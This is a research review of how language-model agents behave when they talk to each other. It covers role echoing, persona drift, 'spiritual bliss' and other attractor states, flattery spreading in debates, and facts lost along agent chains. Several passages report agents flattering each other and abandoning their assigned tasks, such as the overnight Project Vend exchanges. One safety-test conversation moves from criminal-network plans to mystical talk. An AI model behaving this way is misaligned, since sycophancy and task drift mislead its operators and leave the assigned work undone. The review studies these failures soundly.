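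Conversations without echoing were slightly shorter, at 8.7 turns. Echoing may itself lengthen a conversation, since an agent that asks "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" invites another message. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was early, around the third or fourth turn.

The researchers looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a completed transaction, about 93% of the total, so every case they found would appear as a success in a sales log. Because they left out the conversations that failed, they can't tell whether echoing makes a deal more likely to collapse.

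### Training in the assistant's role

Developers train chat models mainly to help a user, which is much closer to a hotel clerk's role than a guest's. An agent playing a customer may fall back on the more familiar role. This would explain why customer agents did most of the echoing in all three buying tasks. The comparison favours the sellers, though, because the researchers used only three seller versions and chose ones that seldom echoed. Running the same models in both roles would be a fairer test.

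The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence. In one hotel booking, Gemini 2.5 Pro acts for the customer but calls the hotel's agent "the user" and plans a polite thank-you before moving on to its next task. The label probably comes from the conversation format, which puts the partner's messages under "user". Such reasoning can also rationalize a reply that the model would have written anyway. Still, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the reasoning rarely included any check on the agent's own role.

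Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models trained as assistants simulate human users poorly, and that better assistants make worse simulated users. They trained separate models to play the user. When one of these models played the user in coding and math conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%, which suggests that ordinary simulated users had made the task too easy.

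Assistant training can't fully explain why agents take on their partner's role. GPT-5 is a strong assistant, yet it had one of the lowest echoing rates. In *CAMEL*, the assistant took over the user's job of giving instructions, which is the opposite of the switch that assistant training would encourage.

A model's internal activity could provide a better test. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and recorded their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They drew a line from the average activations of the characters to those of the model in its default role, the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the Assistant end of this line, and ghosts and bards towards the other.

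Lu and colleagues tracked the models' positions on this line during conversations with simulated users. Coding and writing requests kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away. A model's position depended mostly on the content of the latest user message, which explained 53–77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

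A customer's agent that echoes the hotel would move in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant. Booking a room is a practical, limited task, similar to those that kept models near that end. If assistant training causes echoing, the agent's activations should shift towards the Assistant just before it starts to sound like the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not examine activations, so this prediction is untested.

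Lu and colleagues also built a remedy called *activation capping*, which keeps a model from moving too far from the Assistant. If $h$ is the model's activation, $v$ is a direction of length one that points towards the Assistant and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the current position along the line. If the floor is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests with prompts that use a character to draw them out, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. A floor would hold a customer's agent in the wrong role, but the same formula with "max" in place of "min" sets a ceiling, which might suit that agent better.

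### Fading attention to the instructions

A model computes each new token by weighing all the tokens before it, a step called *attention*. As a conversation grows, the system prompt may receive less of that weight.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that agents followed their own instructions less and less as they talked. In each of 200 conversations, two copies of Llama 2 talked for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to reply only in French and the other to be joyful. To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a standard question and measured how likely the reply was to be in French.

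Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller Llama model. The share stayed nearly level while the agent wrote a message and dropped sharply between messages. Simple dilution would lower the share a little with every token, whoever wrote it. The other speaker's text therefore seems to affect attention to the system prompt more than length alone does.

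One proposed remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the system prompt's share of attention. It changes the share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The agents followed their instructions better but were less accurate on a general knowledge test. When compared at a similar loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages worked better later on. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

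These results show that more attention to an instruction makes a model follow it better. Lost attention may still not have caused the drift, because extra emphasis could help even if the drift had another cause. Fading attention also fits poorly with echoing in the third or fourth turn, when the conversation is still short.

### Following the partner

Li and colleagues also found that agents gradually took on their partner's instruction. In the example above, the French speaker would start to sound joyful, though it never saw the instruction to be joyful and could pick up the tone only from its partner's messages. Fading attention might explain why an agent stops speaking French, but it doesn't explain why the agent starts to sound joyful.

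*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) includes a conversation in which two agents swap roles. One plays a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning, and the other plays the person the client has asked for help. In its second message, the client asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" The other agent agrees that a budget would help. By the end, the client is offering emotional support, and its partner thanks it. Once the client had given advice, each later message reinforced the new roles.

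Luo and Laban trace part of the problem to the labels on the conversation history. If both agents receive the same transcript, a label that is right for one can be wrong for the other. They stored each message with its speaker's name and relabelled the history for each agent, marking messages as its own or its partner's without changing the words. They tested every pairing of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With the ordinary history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. With the relabelled history, the annotators found none, although a language model judge still flagged 3% to 24%.

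Developers can make this change without retraining anything, and it should be among the first things they check. But labelling errors can't explain the rates that Shekkizhar and colleagues found. Their program already labelled the history separately for each agent, and some models still echoed in about 70% of conversations.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models identify a speaker more by style than by label, and go by style when the two conflict. In a conversation between agents, a message labelled "user" usually comes from another assistant model and sounds like an assistant. A customer's agent would then see a history in which both parties sound like helpful staff, so correct labels may not be enough to keep it in its role.

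### Role statements and reminders

The most promising remedy in the echoing study is a *structured response*. Before each message, the agent has to fill in a field with a short description of its role, and the program passes only the message to the partner. With this format, echoing fell to about 9%.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 70% at the top of the range, which came from a Gemini model. The researchers used the format only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models because the Gemini models could not combine it with tools. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were already at 13% or below in every buying task without the format, so most of the improvement probably came from the other GPT models and Sonnet. The result also doesn't establish what causes echoing, because restating the role in the newest part of the context should help whether the agent was losing track of its instructions or following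 its partner too closely.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried reminding agents of their role every few turns, but this made the conversations worse. Their program added the reminder to the end of the agent's own last message in its history. Because a model treats its earlier messages as examples of how it writes, some agents began copying the reminder. One customer's agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed and asked whether it needed anything else for its visit. The agent then added the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction", followed by "You are a customer agent."

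The reminder's placement seems to be at fault, because hidden reminders have worked elsewhere. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD talking to a friend. Their program showed the agent a reminder for one reply and then deleted it, so it did not stay in the conversation history. Four judges rated the students' symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 without reminders, and from 26.3 to 13.2 when the program repeated the full description of the student three times.

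Once the reminders began, repeating the description slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a short note to remember the persona slowed it by 22–27%. The best method, which slowed it by 87%, used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a specific correction. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the correcting model saw the same ratings the researchers used to measure success. The students in these conversations were losing their own personas, not taking on their friends' roles, so the percentages may not apply to echoing.

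Leins and colleagues found that sending a standard reminder on a fixed schedule worked about as well overall as waiting for signs of drift, and it needed no monitoring.

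## Open-ended conversations that settle into fixed patterns

The simulated students and hotel guests had assigned roles. Researchers have also let agents talk to each other with almost no instructions, to see where the conversation goes without outside direction. Many of these conversations end in much the same way however they begin. Such an ending is called an *attractor*, a mathematical term for a state that a system settles into from many different starting points.

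### From philosophy to silence

In May 2025, Anthropic described the best-known example in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report published with the model. Its staff connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly, and later exchanged poetry, Sanskrit and emoji. Near the end of one conversation, one copy sent only the word "Silence" in brackets, and the other answered "Perfect stillness". Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

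Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression, but in the system card, the figure of 90–100% covers only the talk about consciousness. For the later stages, Anthropic says that "most" conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30.

Word counts from 200 conversations also suggest that the wordless endings were less common than the philosophical discussion. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, while the most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of them. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but one transcript contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

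The pattern also depended on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could, they did so after about seven turns, typically after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before any spiritual talk. People also thank each other when a conversation is over, so some of what followed in the longer runs may be a farewell that the copies had no way to finish.

In Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behavior. Claude began with plans for a criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate" and a "pathless path".

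### Repetition without instructions

Claude is an assistant, and Anthropic's prompts invited it to explore, but a conversation can get stuck without either condition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. They used Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion weights, and Llama 2, with 13 billion, and gave neither any instructions. Each run began with one of 50 sentences from sources such as news articles, novels and scientific papers, and the models then took turns continuing each other's text, 25 times each.

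In 35 of the 50 runs, the text became repetitive. One run began with a remark about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. It then became a list of errands, in which every sentence began "I like to go to the local" and only the place changed, from pharmacy to post office to library. Once a loop started, it usually lasted until the end of the run. Some of the other 15 runs jumped to computer code or columns of numbers.

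The setup made loops likely because each model saw only the other's latest message, capped at 50 tokens. When a repeated phrase fills that message, the model has nothing else to continue from, whereas an agent with a full history still has its instructions and the earlier conversation. Maiti and colleagues also did not let either model continue its own text for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the second model contributed to the repetition.

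### Pull and drift between different models

If each model has its own habitual ending, a conversation between two different models could reach either model's ending or a different one. Ko and Geiping tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos and the death penalty. They told one agent that it believed in the case for a proposal and the other that it believed in the case against. Some debates were between copies of one model (self-play), and others were between two different models from a set of seven.

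To compare the endings, Ko and Geiping used an *embedding*, which turns each message into a list of numbers (384 in this case). These lists can be treated as points in space, where messages with similar content lie close together. They subtracted the average for each topic to compare, for example, a debate about zoos with one about taxes. An agent's final message is its *endpoint*.

Let $s_A$ be the endpoint of model A in self-play, $s_B$ the endpoint of model B in self-play, and $m$ the endpoint of A after a debate with B. *Partnerward pull* measures how far A has moved along the straight line towards B's usual ending:

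$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

*Off-axis drift* measures how far A has moved away from that line, as a fraction of its length:

$$\delta^{\perp} = \frac{\lVert (m - s_A) - \alpha\,(s_B - s_A)\rVert}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert}$$

Suppose that in self-play A ends at (0, 0) and B ends at (2, 0), and that A ends at (0.8, 1.0) after debating B. The self-play endpoints are 2 units apart. The debate moved A's endpoint 0.8 units along the line toward B's, so the pull is 0.8/2 = 0.4. It also moved A's endpoint 1.0 unit sideways, so the off-axis drift is 1.0/2 = 0.5.

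*Contraction* measures how much closer two models end up when they debate each other. If B ends the mixed debate at (1.6, 1.0), the final messages are 0.8 units apart instead of 2, a contraction of 60%.

Contraction averaged 23.6% across the pairs, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart than in self-play, to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The table gives each model's average pull and drift. The last column, calculated here from those averages, is the remaining distance to the partner's self-play endpoint, $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + (\delta^{\perp})^2}$. A value of 1 means the agent ended no closer to that point than it did in self-play.

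| Model | Pull | Off-axis drift | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.96 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 1.04 |

Ko and Geiping conclude that Claude Haiku resists its partners and that GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to sway. The evidence about GPT-4.1 nano is thin because it debated only GPT-4o mini, while Claude Haiku debated five other models.

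### How much of the movement is influence

Every model moved further sideways than towards its partner, and most ended about as far from the partner's usual ending as they were in self-play. Average influence is also much lower when measured by straight-line distance (0.12, in an appendix table) than by movement along the line towards the partner (0.36).

The pull can be positive even when the partner has no influence. Suppose A ends half of its debates at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1), whoever its partner is, and B always ends at (2, 0) in self-play. The pull is 0 when A's self-play and mixed debates end at the same point and 0.4 when they end at different points, so it averages 0.2. This bias arises because the line towards B starts from A's self-play endpoint, which is itself partly due to chance.

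Repeating each debate several times would show how large this effect is. Ko and Geiping repeated some self-play debates three times and found that the repeats ended in similar regions. They did not repeat the mixed debates, and their error estimates reflect variation between topics, not between runs of the same debate.

To compare the off-axis drift with ordinary variation between topics, they replaced A's mixed endpoint with its self-play endpoint from a different topic and measured the drift again. The average was 0.752, against 0.817 for the real debates. Most of the off-axis drift is therefore no larger than the ordinary difference between self-play debates on different topics.

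Contraction avoids the bias in the pull measure, but the two final messages of a mixed debate come from the same conversation, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate ones. If a debate about zoos has turned to breeding programs, both agents will be writing about breeding programs at the end, even if neither has affected the other's style. A fairer baseline would compare final messages from two separate mixed debates on the same topic.

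It is also unclear whether the self-play endings are attractors at all. Ko and Geiping's main score for how well the models' regions are separated can't be below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of each set. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Every model scores above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation, but this doesn't establish separation. A second test, which runs from −1 to 1, gives 0.066 for grouping by model, which is more than chance would produce but indicates heavy overlap. For five of eight models, the messages on different topics were also more spread out at the end than at the start, though they would be expected to become less spread out if they were all approaching a single point.

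The differences between models are harder to explain by chance. Chance variation would raise the measured pull most for a model whose endings vary a lot. The variance of Claude Haiku's endings across topics was about four times that of Gemini Flash's, yet Gemini moved much further towards Claude than Claude did towards Gemini. Grok and Qwen appear twice in the list of pairs, once in each order, and Qwen had the stronger pull both times, by 0.23 and 0.26.

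### Habits that spread and opinions that do not

The clearest evidence that models influence their partners comes from the scores a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation instead of the topic, and its partners did this more than when they talked to copies of themselves. Their scores for this trait rose by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.04.

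In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and also began analyzing the conversation. Claude had identified the problem correctly, but neither agent went back to arguing about phones.

Gemini Flash Lite spread flattery. When it debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two ended up trading compliments, each calling the other's commitment inspiring. Debates in general became friendlier. Between the first and last few turns, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the share of rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The agents were supposed to argue opposite sides, so this is also task drift.

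Ko and Geiping measured the agents' opinions separately, with a questionnaire after every turn, and found no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models moved towards neutral whichever side they were on. Some GPT agents that began as opponents became supporters, while Grok remained strongly supportive. Agents can therefore come to sound alike while they still disagree, so a developer who monitors only the similarity of their messages could wrongly conclude that they agree.

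### Which newer models reach the bliss state

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for spiritual endings in seven newer models. They ran five 60-message conversations between two copies of each model. The prompt offered "complete freedom to explore any topic", and the first message was "Hello!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each conversation to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two phases as bliss.

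Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there, so the state is not specific to Anthropic's models. Two Gemini agents ended by sending each other the single word "Presence", and two Qwen agents repeated "Forever in the quiet."

Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases, but their conversations could still go off course. Two Grok agents became absorbed in an imaginary lawsuit about a flood and began message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The judge placed this conversation in the first phase, "initialization", because the scale was built around the bliss state and had no category for other endings. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth and then got stuck offering to help each other lay it out as a PDF.

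An Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, reports similar variety. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems, and Grok ended up producing word salad. The conversations of OLMo, an open model, had no characteristic ending, though some became a long series of goodbyes.

The prompt may encourage the spiritual endings. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the agents to follow whatever "calls to you" and "emerges naturally", which is close to the language of a meditation class. They varied the prompt's description of the agents and the opening message in only a few runs. A plain instruction such as "Talk about anything" would be a useful comparison.

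### Whether small biases amplify each other

A popular explanation is that conversations between copies of a model amplify the model's small biases. Scott Alexander proposes in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that a bias too small to notice in a single output can grow out of control when a model repeatedly builds on what it has written. If Claude's replies are slightly warmer and more spiritual than the messages it receives, the conversation will become warmer and more spiritual with each reply.

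A simple formula shows what this requires. Let $x_t$ be the warmth of message $t$, $b$ the small amount of warmth that the model adds of its own accord, and $a$ the fraction of its partner's warmth that it returns:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the warmth starts at zero. If $a$ is 0.5, the warmth levels off at 0.2, and if $a$ is 0.9, it levels off at 1.0. If $a$ is 1.1, the warmth passes 16 after 30 messages and keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the agents running out of warmer things to write. The same small bias can be harmless or dominant, depending on how strongly each agent responds to the other, which could explain why some models reach the bliss state and others don't.

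Not every bias grows in this way. When Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss a topic without assigning them sides, the copies' opinions settled at a level typical of that model and did not become steadily more extreme. An explanation for the escalating warmth would have to account for this difference.

A model may not need a partner to reach the first stage, talk about consciousness. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a single model will describe having experiences if a prompt makes it attend to its own processing. The experiment does not show that such a model would go on to the later stages of thanks and silence. Two copies of a model that meet with no topic have little to discuss apart from themselves, and Lu and colleagues found that discussions about the nature of AI move models away from their usual role as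 assistants.

One way to test this explanation is to make an ordinary message from the middle of a conversation slightly warmer and leave everything else the same. If the reply becomes warmer by more than the message did, the agents are amplifying each other. If it becomes warmer by less, the effect should fade.

A second test would use a program to remove praise and spiritual language from each message, but keep its content, before passing it to the other agent. If the amplification hypothesis is right, the conversation should then stay ordinary. If the agents still end up discussing cosmic unity, they may be following a familiar story about two machines that meet and discover that they have minds. None of these studies included either test.

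### Whether a concrete task prevents such endings

The 13% rate in Anthropic's safety tests suggests that a task makes the bliss state less common but does not prevent it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using DeepSeek V4 Flash conversations with the same prompt but different first messages. All five conversations that began with "Hello!" reached the bliss state, while none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did. The result is tentative because there were so few runs, but a difference this complete would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

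Anthropic's *Project Vend* experiment (2025) is an example from a real business. A Claude agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. For the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash that used the same model. Cash set sales targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for agents.

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and that the conversation had turned to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, with $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and replied with its own list of ultimate completion metrics.

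A footnote compares these conversations to the bliss state in Claude Opus 4, but they developed differently. The published messages don't discuss philosophy or consciousness. They read like a sales report in which the agents still include revenue figures but congratulate each other more extravagantly each time. This fits the amplification hypothesis, and it shows that agents can keep using the vocabulary of a task after they have stopped working on it.

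Anthropic eventually solved most of the problem with "more aggressive prompting". Anthropic doesn't give the wording or the number of nights affected, so it's unclear from its account how common the problem was or which instruction helped. Sales targets and a reporting line were not enough by themselves to keep the agents on task.

Agents may be less likely to settle into a fixed pattern when the task keeps bringing new information into the conversation. An arithmetic problem requires a next step, and a customer's order requires a price and a delivery date. Anthropic doesn't say whether any orders arrived during those nights. If none did, the only new text for each agent to respond to was the other's praise. A developer could test whether new information makes a difference by sending the agents a few orders every hour on some nights and none on others.

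## Messages that change as they pass from agent to agent

Most of the agents described so far could see at least part of the earlier conversation, but in many pipelines an agent sees only the previous agent's output. One agent might summarize a report, a second translate the summary, and a third draft an email from the translation. If the first agent leaves out a date, the third cannot recover it.

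Psychologists use *transmission chains*, a laboratory version of the telephone game, to study how messages change as people pass them on. Researchers now run such chains with language models. In most of them, a program calls a single model repeatedly, each time with an empty history, so it makes no difference whether we count the chain as one agent or fifty.

### Fifty retellings of the same text

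In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles or social media comments. Depending on the chain, each agent had to rephrase the text it received without changing its meaning, continue it, or write something new inspired by it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader would need).

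One starting text was an angry comment to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. It opens, "You are certainly no friend of mine." After 50 rephrasings, GPT-3.5 had produced a calm note from someone who needs "to end our friendship" because the other person won't apologize. The note keeps the complaints but drops the quotations, and it implies that the two people had been friends. Two other chains started from the same comment. One, where the task was to take inspiration from the text, ended in an essay on genuine connections, and the other, where the task was to continue it, ended in a farewell to a dead friend.

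To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

The strength of the attractor is $1 - s$, and its position is $I/(1-s)$, the value that the line leaves unchanged. Suppose a text with a positivity of 0 ends at 0.4 and a text with a positivity of 1 ends at 0.6. The slope $s$ is 0.2 and the intercept $I$ is 0.4, so the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.5.

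The pull was strongest when agents continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. This is partly because an agent that continues a text passes on only the continuation, so the original leaves the chain at the first step. But further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instructions allowed gave the same result. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero.

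A slope near zero means that how a text starts no longer predicts how it ends, but the final texts can still differ from one another. With both Llama models, for example, positivity split into two clusters, so a single "position" could fall between them, where there are few texts.

Testing a single output can also mislead a developer. When agents took inspiration from the texts they received, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic.

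### Facts lost in translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy, which Perez and colleagues did not. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, they had a model translate short English passages into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the claims in each new English version against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so leaving a fact out does not lower it. The table gives the average change in score per round for news articles.

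| Intermediate language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These figures can't be plain averages over all 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 and falls by 0.038 a round would reach zero after about 26 rounds. They are more useful for comparing languages than for predicting how far the score will fall in a given chain.

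Mohamed and colleagues suggest that text degrades more when passed through languages that differ more from English or appear less in the training data. The alphabet alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Mistral lost facts slightly faster through Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, than through Chinese.

One chain through Thai starts with a story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus has been fined $50,000 because a rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the rock has hit the bus, and the bus has received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 stays in the story through all 100 rounds, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout, so a program that checked only for the number would find nothing wrong.

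Adding a second model did not prevent the loss. When the program chose between Llama and Mistral at random for each translation, the loss through Thai was 0.035 per round, nearly as large as with Mistral alone. Chains through several languages lost almost everything early, scoring 0.063 by the tenth round with French and Thai in each round, and 0.054 with four intermediate languages. The four-language chain also had five translations per round instead of three, so its faster decline may come from the extra steps rather than the variety of languages.

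Mohamed and colleagues reduced the losses in two ways. First, they lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at 1.0 it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness will keep returning the same passage once it has left it unchanged. Second, they used a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. With this prompt, the model preserved more facts than it did with a plain request to translate.

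Both tests used Llama and only 30 articles, and the temperature test used French, the easiest language. Neither method can recover a fact that an earlier step lost.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that a model that keeps paraphrasing its own output usually ends up alternating between two versions. They had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Given a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in rounds seven and nine, and that it "acts as a protection" in round eight.

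Each chain's score measures how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. For comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32.

The cycle makes sense because a paraphrase has to differ from its input. If a model's most likely rewording of version A is version B, and its most likely rewording of B is A, it will alternate between the two. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and required the next one to differ from both, it cycled through three versions instead.

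Alternating prompts, alternating between four models and raising the temperature all failed to break the cycle. The standard setup encouraged repetition, though, because the program sampled ten paraphrases at each step and kept the most probable one. Picking one at random instead weakened the cycle.

These chains mostly preserved the meaning, so a cycle is not a failure in itself, but it can waste work. Requests to polish a paragraph scored 0.86, which suggests that two agents asked to keep polishing each other's drafts could trade the same two versions indefinitely.

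### Why the first message stops mattering

A result from research on human language gives a possible reason why chains lose their starting point. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. (A training method in the next section borrows the idea.)

Each learner has a *prior*, the probability it gives to each possibility before it sees any evidence. It reads a message $d$ and updates the probability of each hypothesis $h$ with Bayes' rule:

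$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then picks a belief at random according to these updated probabilities and writes a message based on it for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner holds a given belief approaches that belief's prior probability, whatever the first message was.

Suppose a customer wants a refund, but every agent in a pipeline starts out 80% sure that customers want an exchange. Each message is right 90% of the time: the customer's about what the customer wants, and each agent's about what that agent believes. If the first agent reads "refund", the probability it gives to an exchange is

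$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.308$$

The first agent interprets the request as an exchange with probability 0.308 if the first message contains "refund" and 0.973 if it contains "exchange" by mistake. The message contains "refund" 90% of the time, so the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.37.

The second agent hears only from the first. If the first believes "refund", the second ends up believing "exchange" with probability 0.374, by the same calculation. If the first believes "exchange", the probability is 0.906. With $p_n$ as the chance that agent $n$ believes "exchange",

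$$p_{n+1} = 0.906\,p_n + 0.374\,(1 - p_n)$$

The chance is 0.57 after two steps, 0.68 after three and 0.77 after five, and it approaches 0.8 as more steps are added. If the customer had wanted an exchange, the chance after five steps would be 0.81. The fifth agent's belief is therefore almost the same whatever the customer asked for.

None of these agents reasons badly, but the prior enters the calculation at every step and the customer's request only once. If each agent instead read a new message from the customer, the chance of a wrong belief would stay at 0.37.

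### Where language models break the assumptions

The theorem requires learners to pick beliefs at random in proportion to their probability. If the agents in the refund example always picked the most likely belief, each would believe the message it read, and the chance of "exchange" would approach 0.5 instead of 0.8. If messages were right only 75% of the time, every such agent would conclude "exchange" regardless of the message it read. A language model at a low temperature may behave more like a learner that always picks the most likely belief. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for distinguishing the two kinds of learner in language models.

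The chain must also be able to move between beliefs. A language model can copy a message word for word, and if every agent does that, the message never changes. Griffiths and Kalish also discuss a chain that switches between two languages at every step, so its state always depends on where it started and whether the number of steps is odd or even. The paraphrase cycles come close to this case.

Real pipelines often mix models and give each agent its own instructions, so the agents may not share a prior. Language models may not even have priors in the relevant sense. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assume that they do and run 100 chains with GPT-4 to estimate its expectations about quantities such as human life expectancy. Perez and colleagues avoid this assumption and measure only how the texts change.

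The theorem therefore gives us reason to expect chains to move towards what a model assigns high probability, but we can't use it to predict where a particular pipeline will end up.

### Requirements lost between agents

The chains above were artificial, and every agent in them had the same job. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested a system in which a main agent delegates work to specialized sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent did not pass on a detail that a sub-agent needed. In one case, the missing detail was `file_data`, the name of the field that held a contract. The coding agent guessed other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. On compliance tasks, builds with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap may arise because details are easier to lose in harder tasks.

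Sometimes an agent passes on nothing. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a project in which 98 of 554 worker agents handed over no results. The system could not distinguish a worker that had found nothing from one that had not reported. These counts don't show how often the missing results changed the final answer.

Omission is one of several errors that occur when one agent hands work to another. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorted 824 hand-off errors into four types. Corrupted intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing information 29.1% and unclear references 27.3%. In the remaining 6.8%, the agent was not suited to the work it received.

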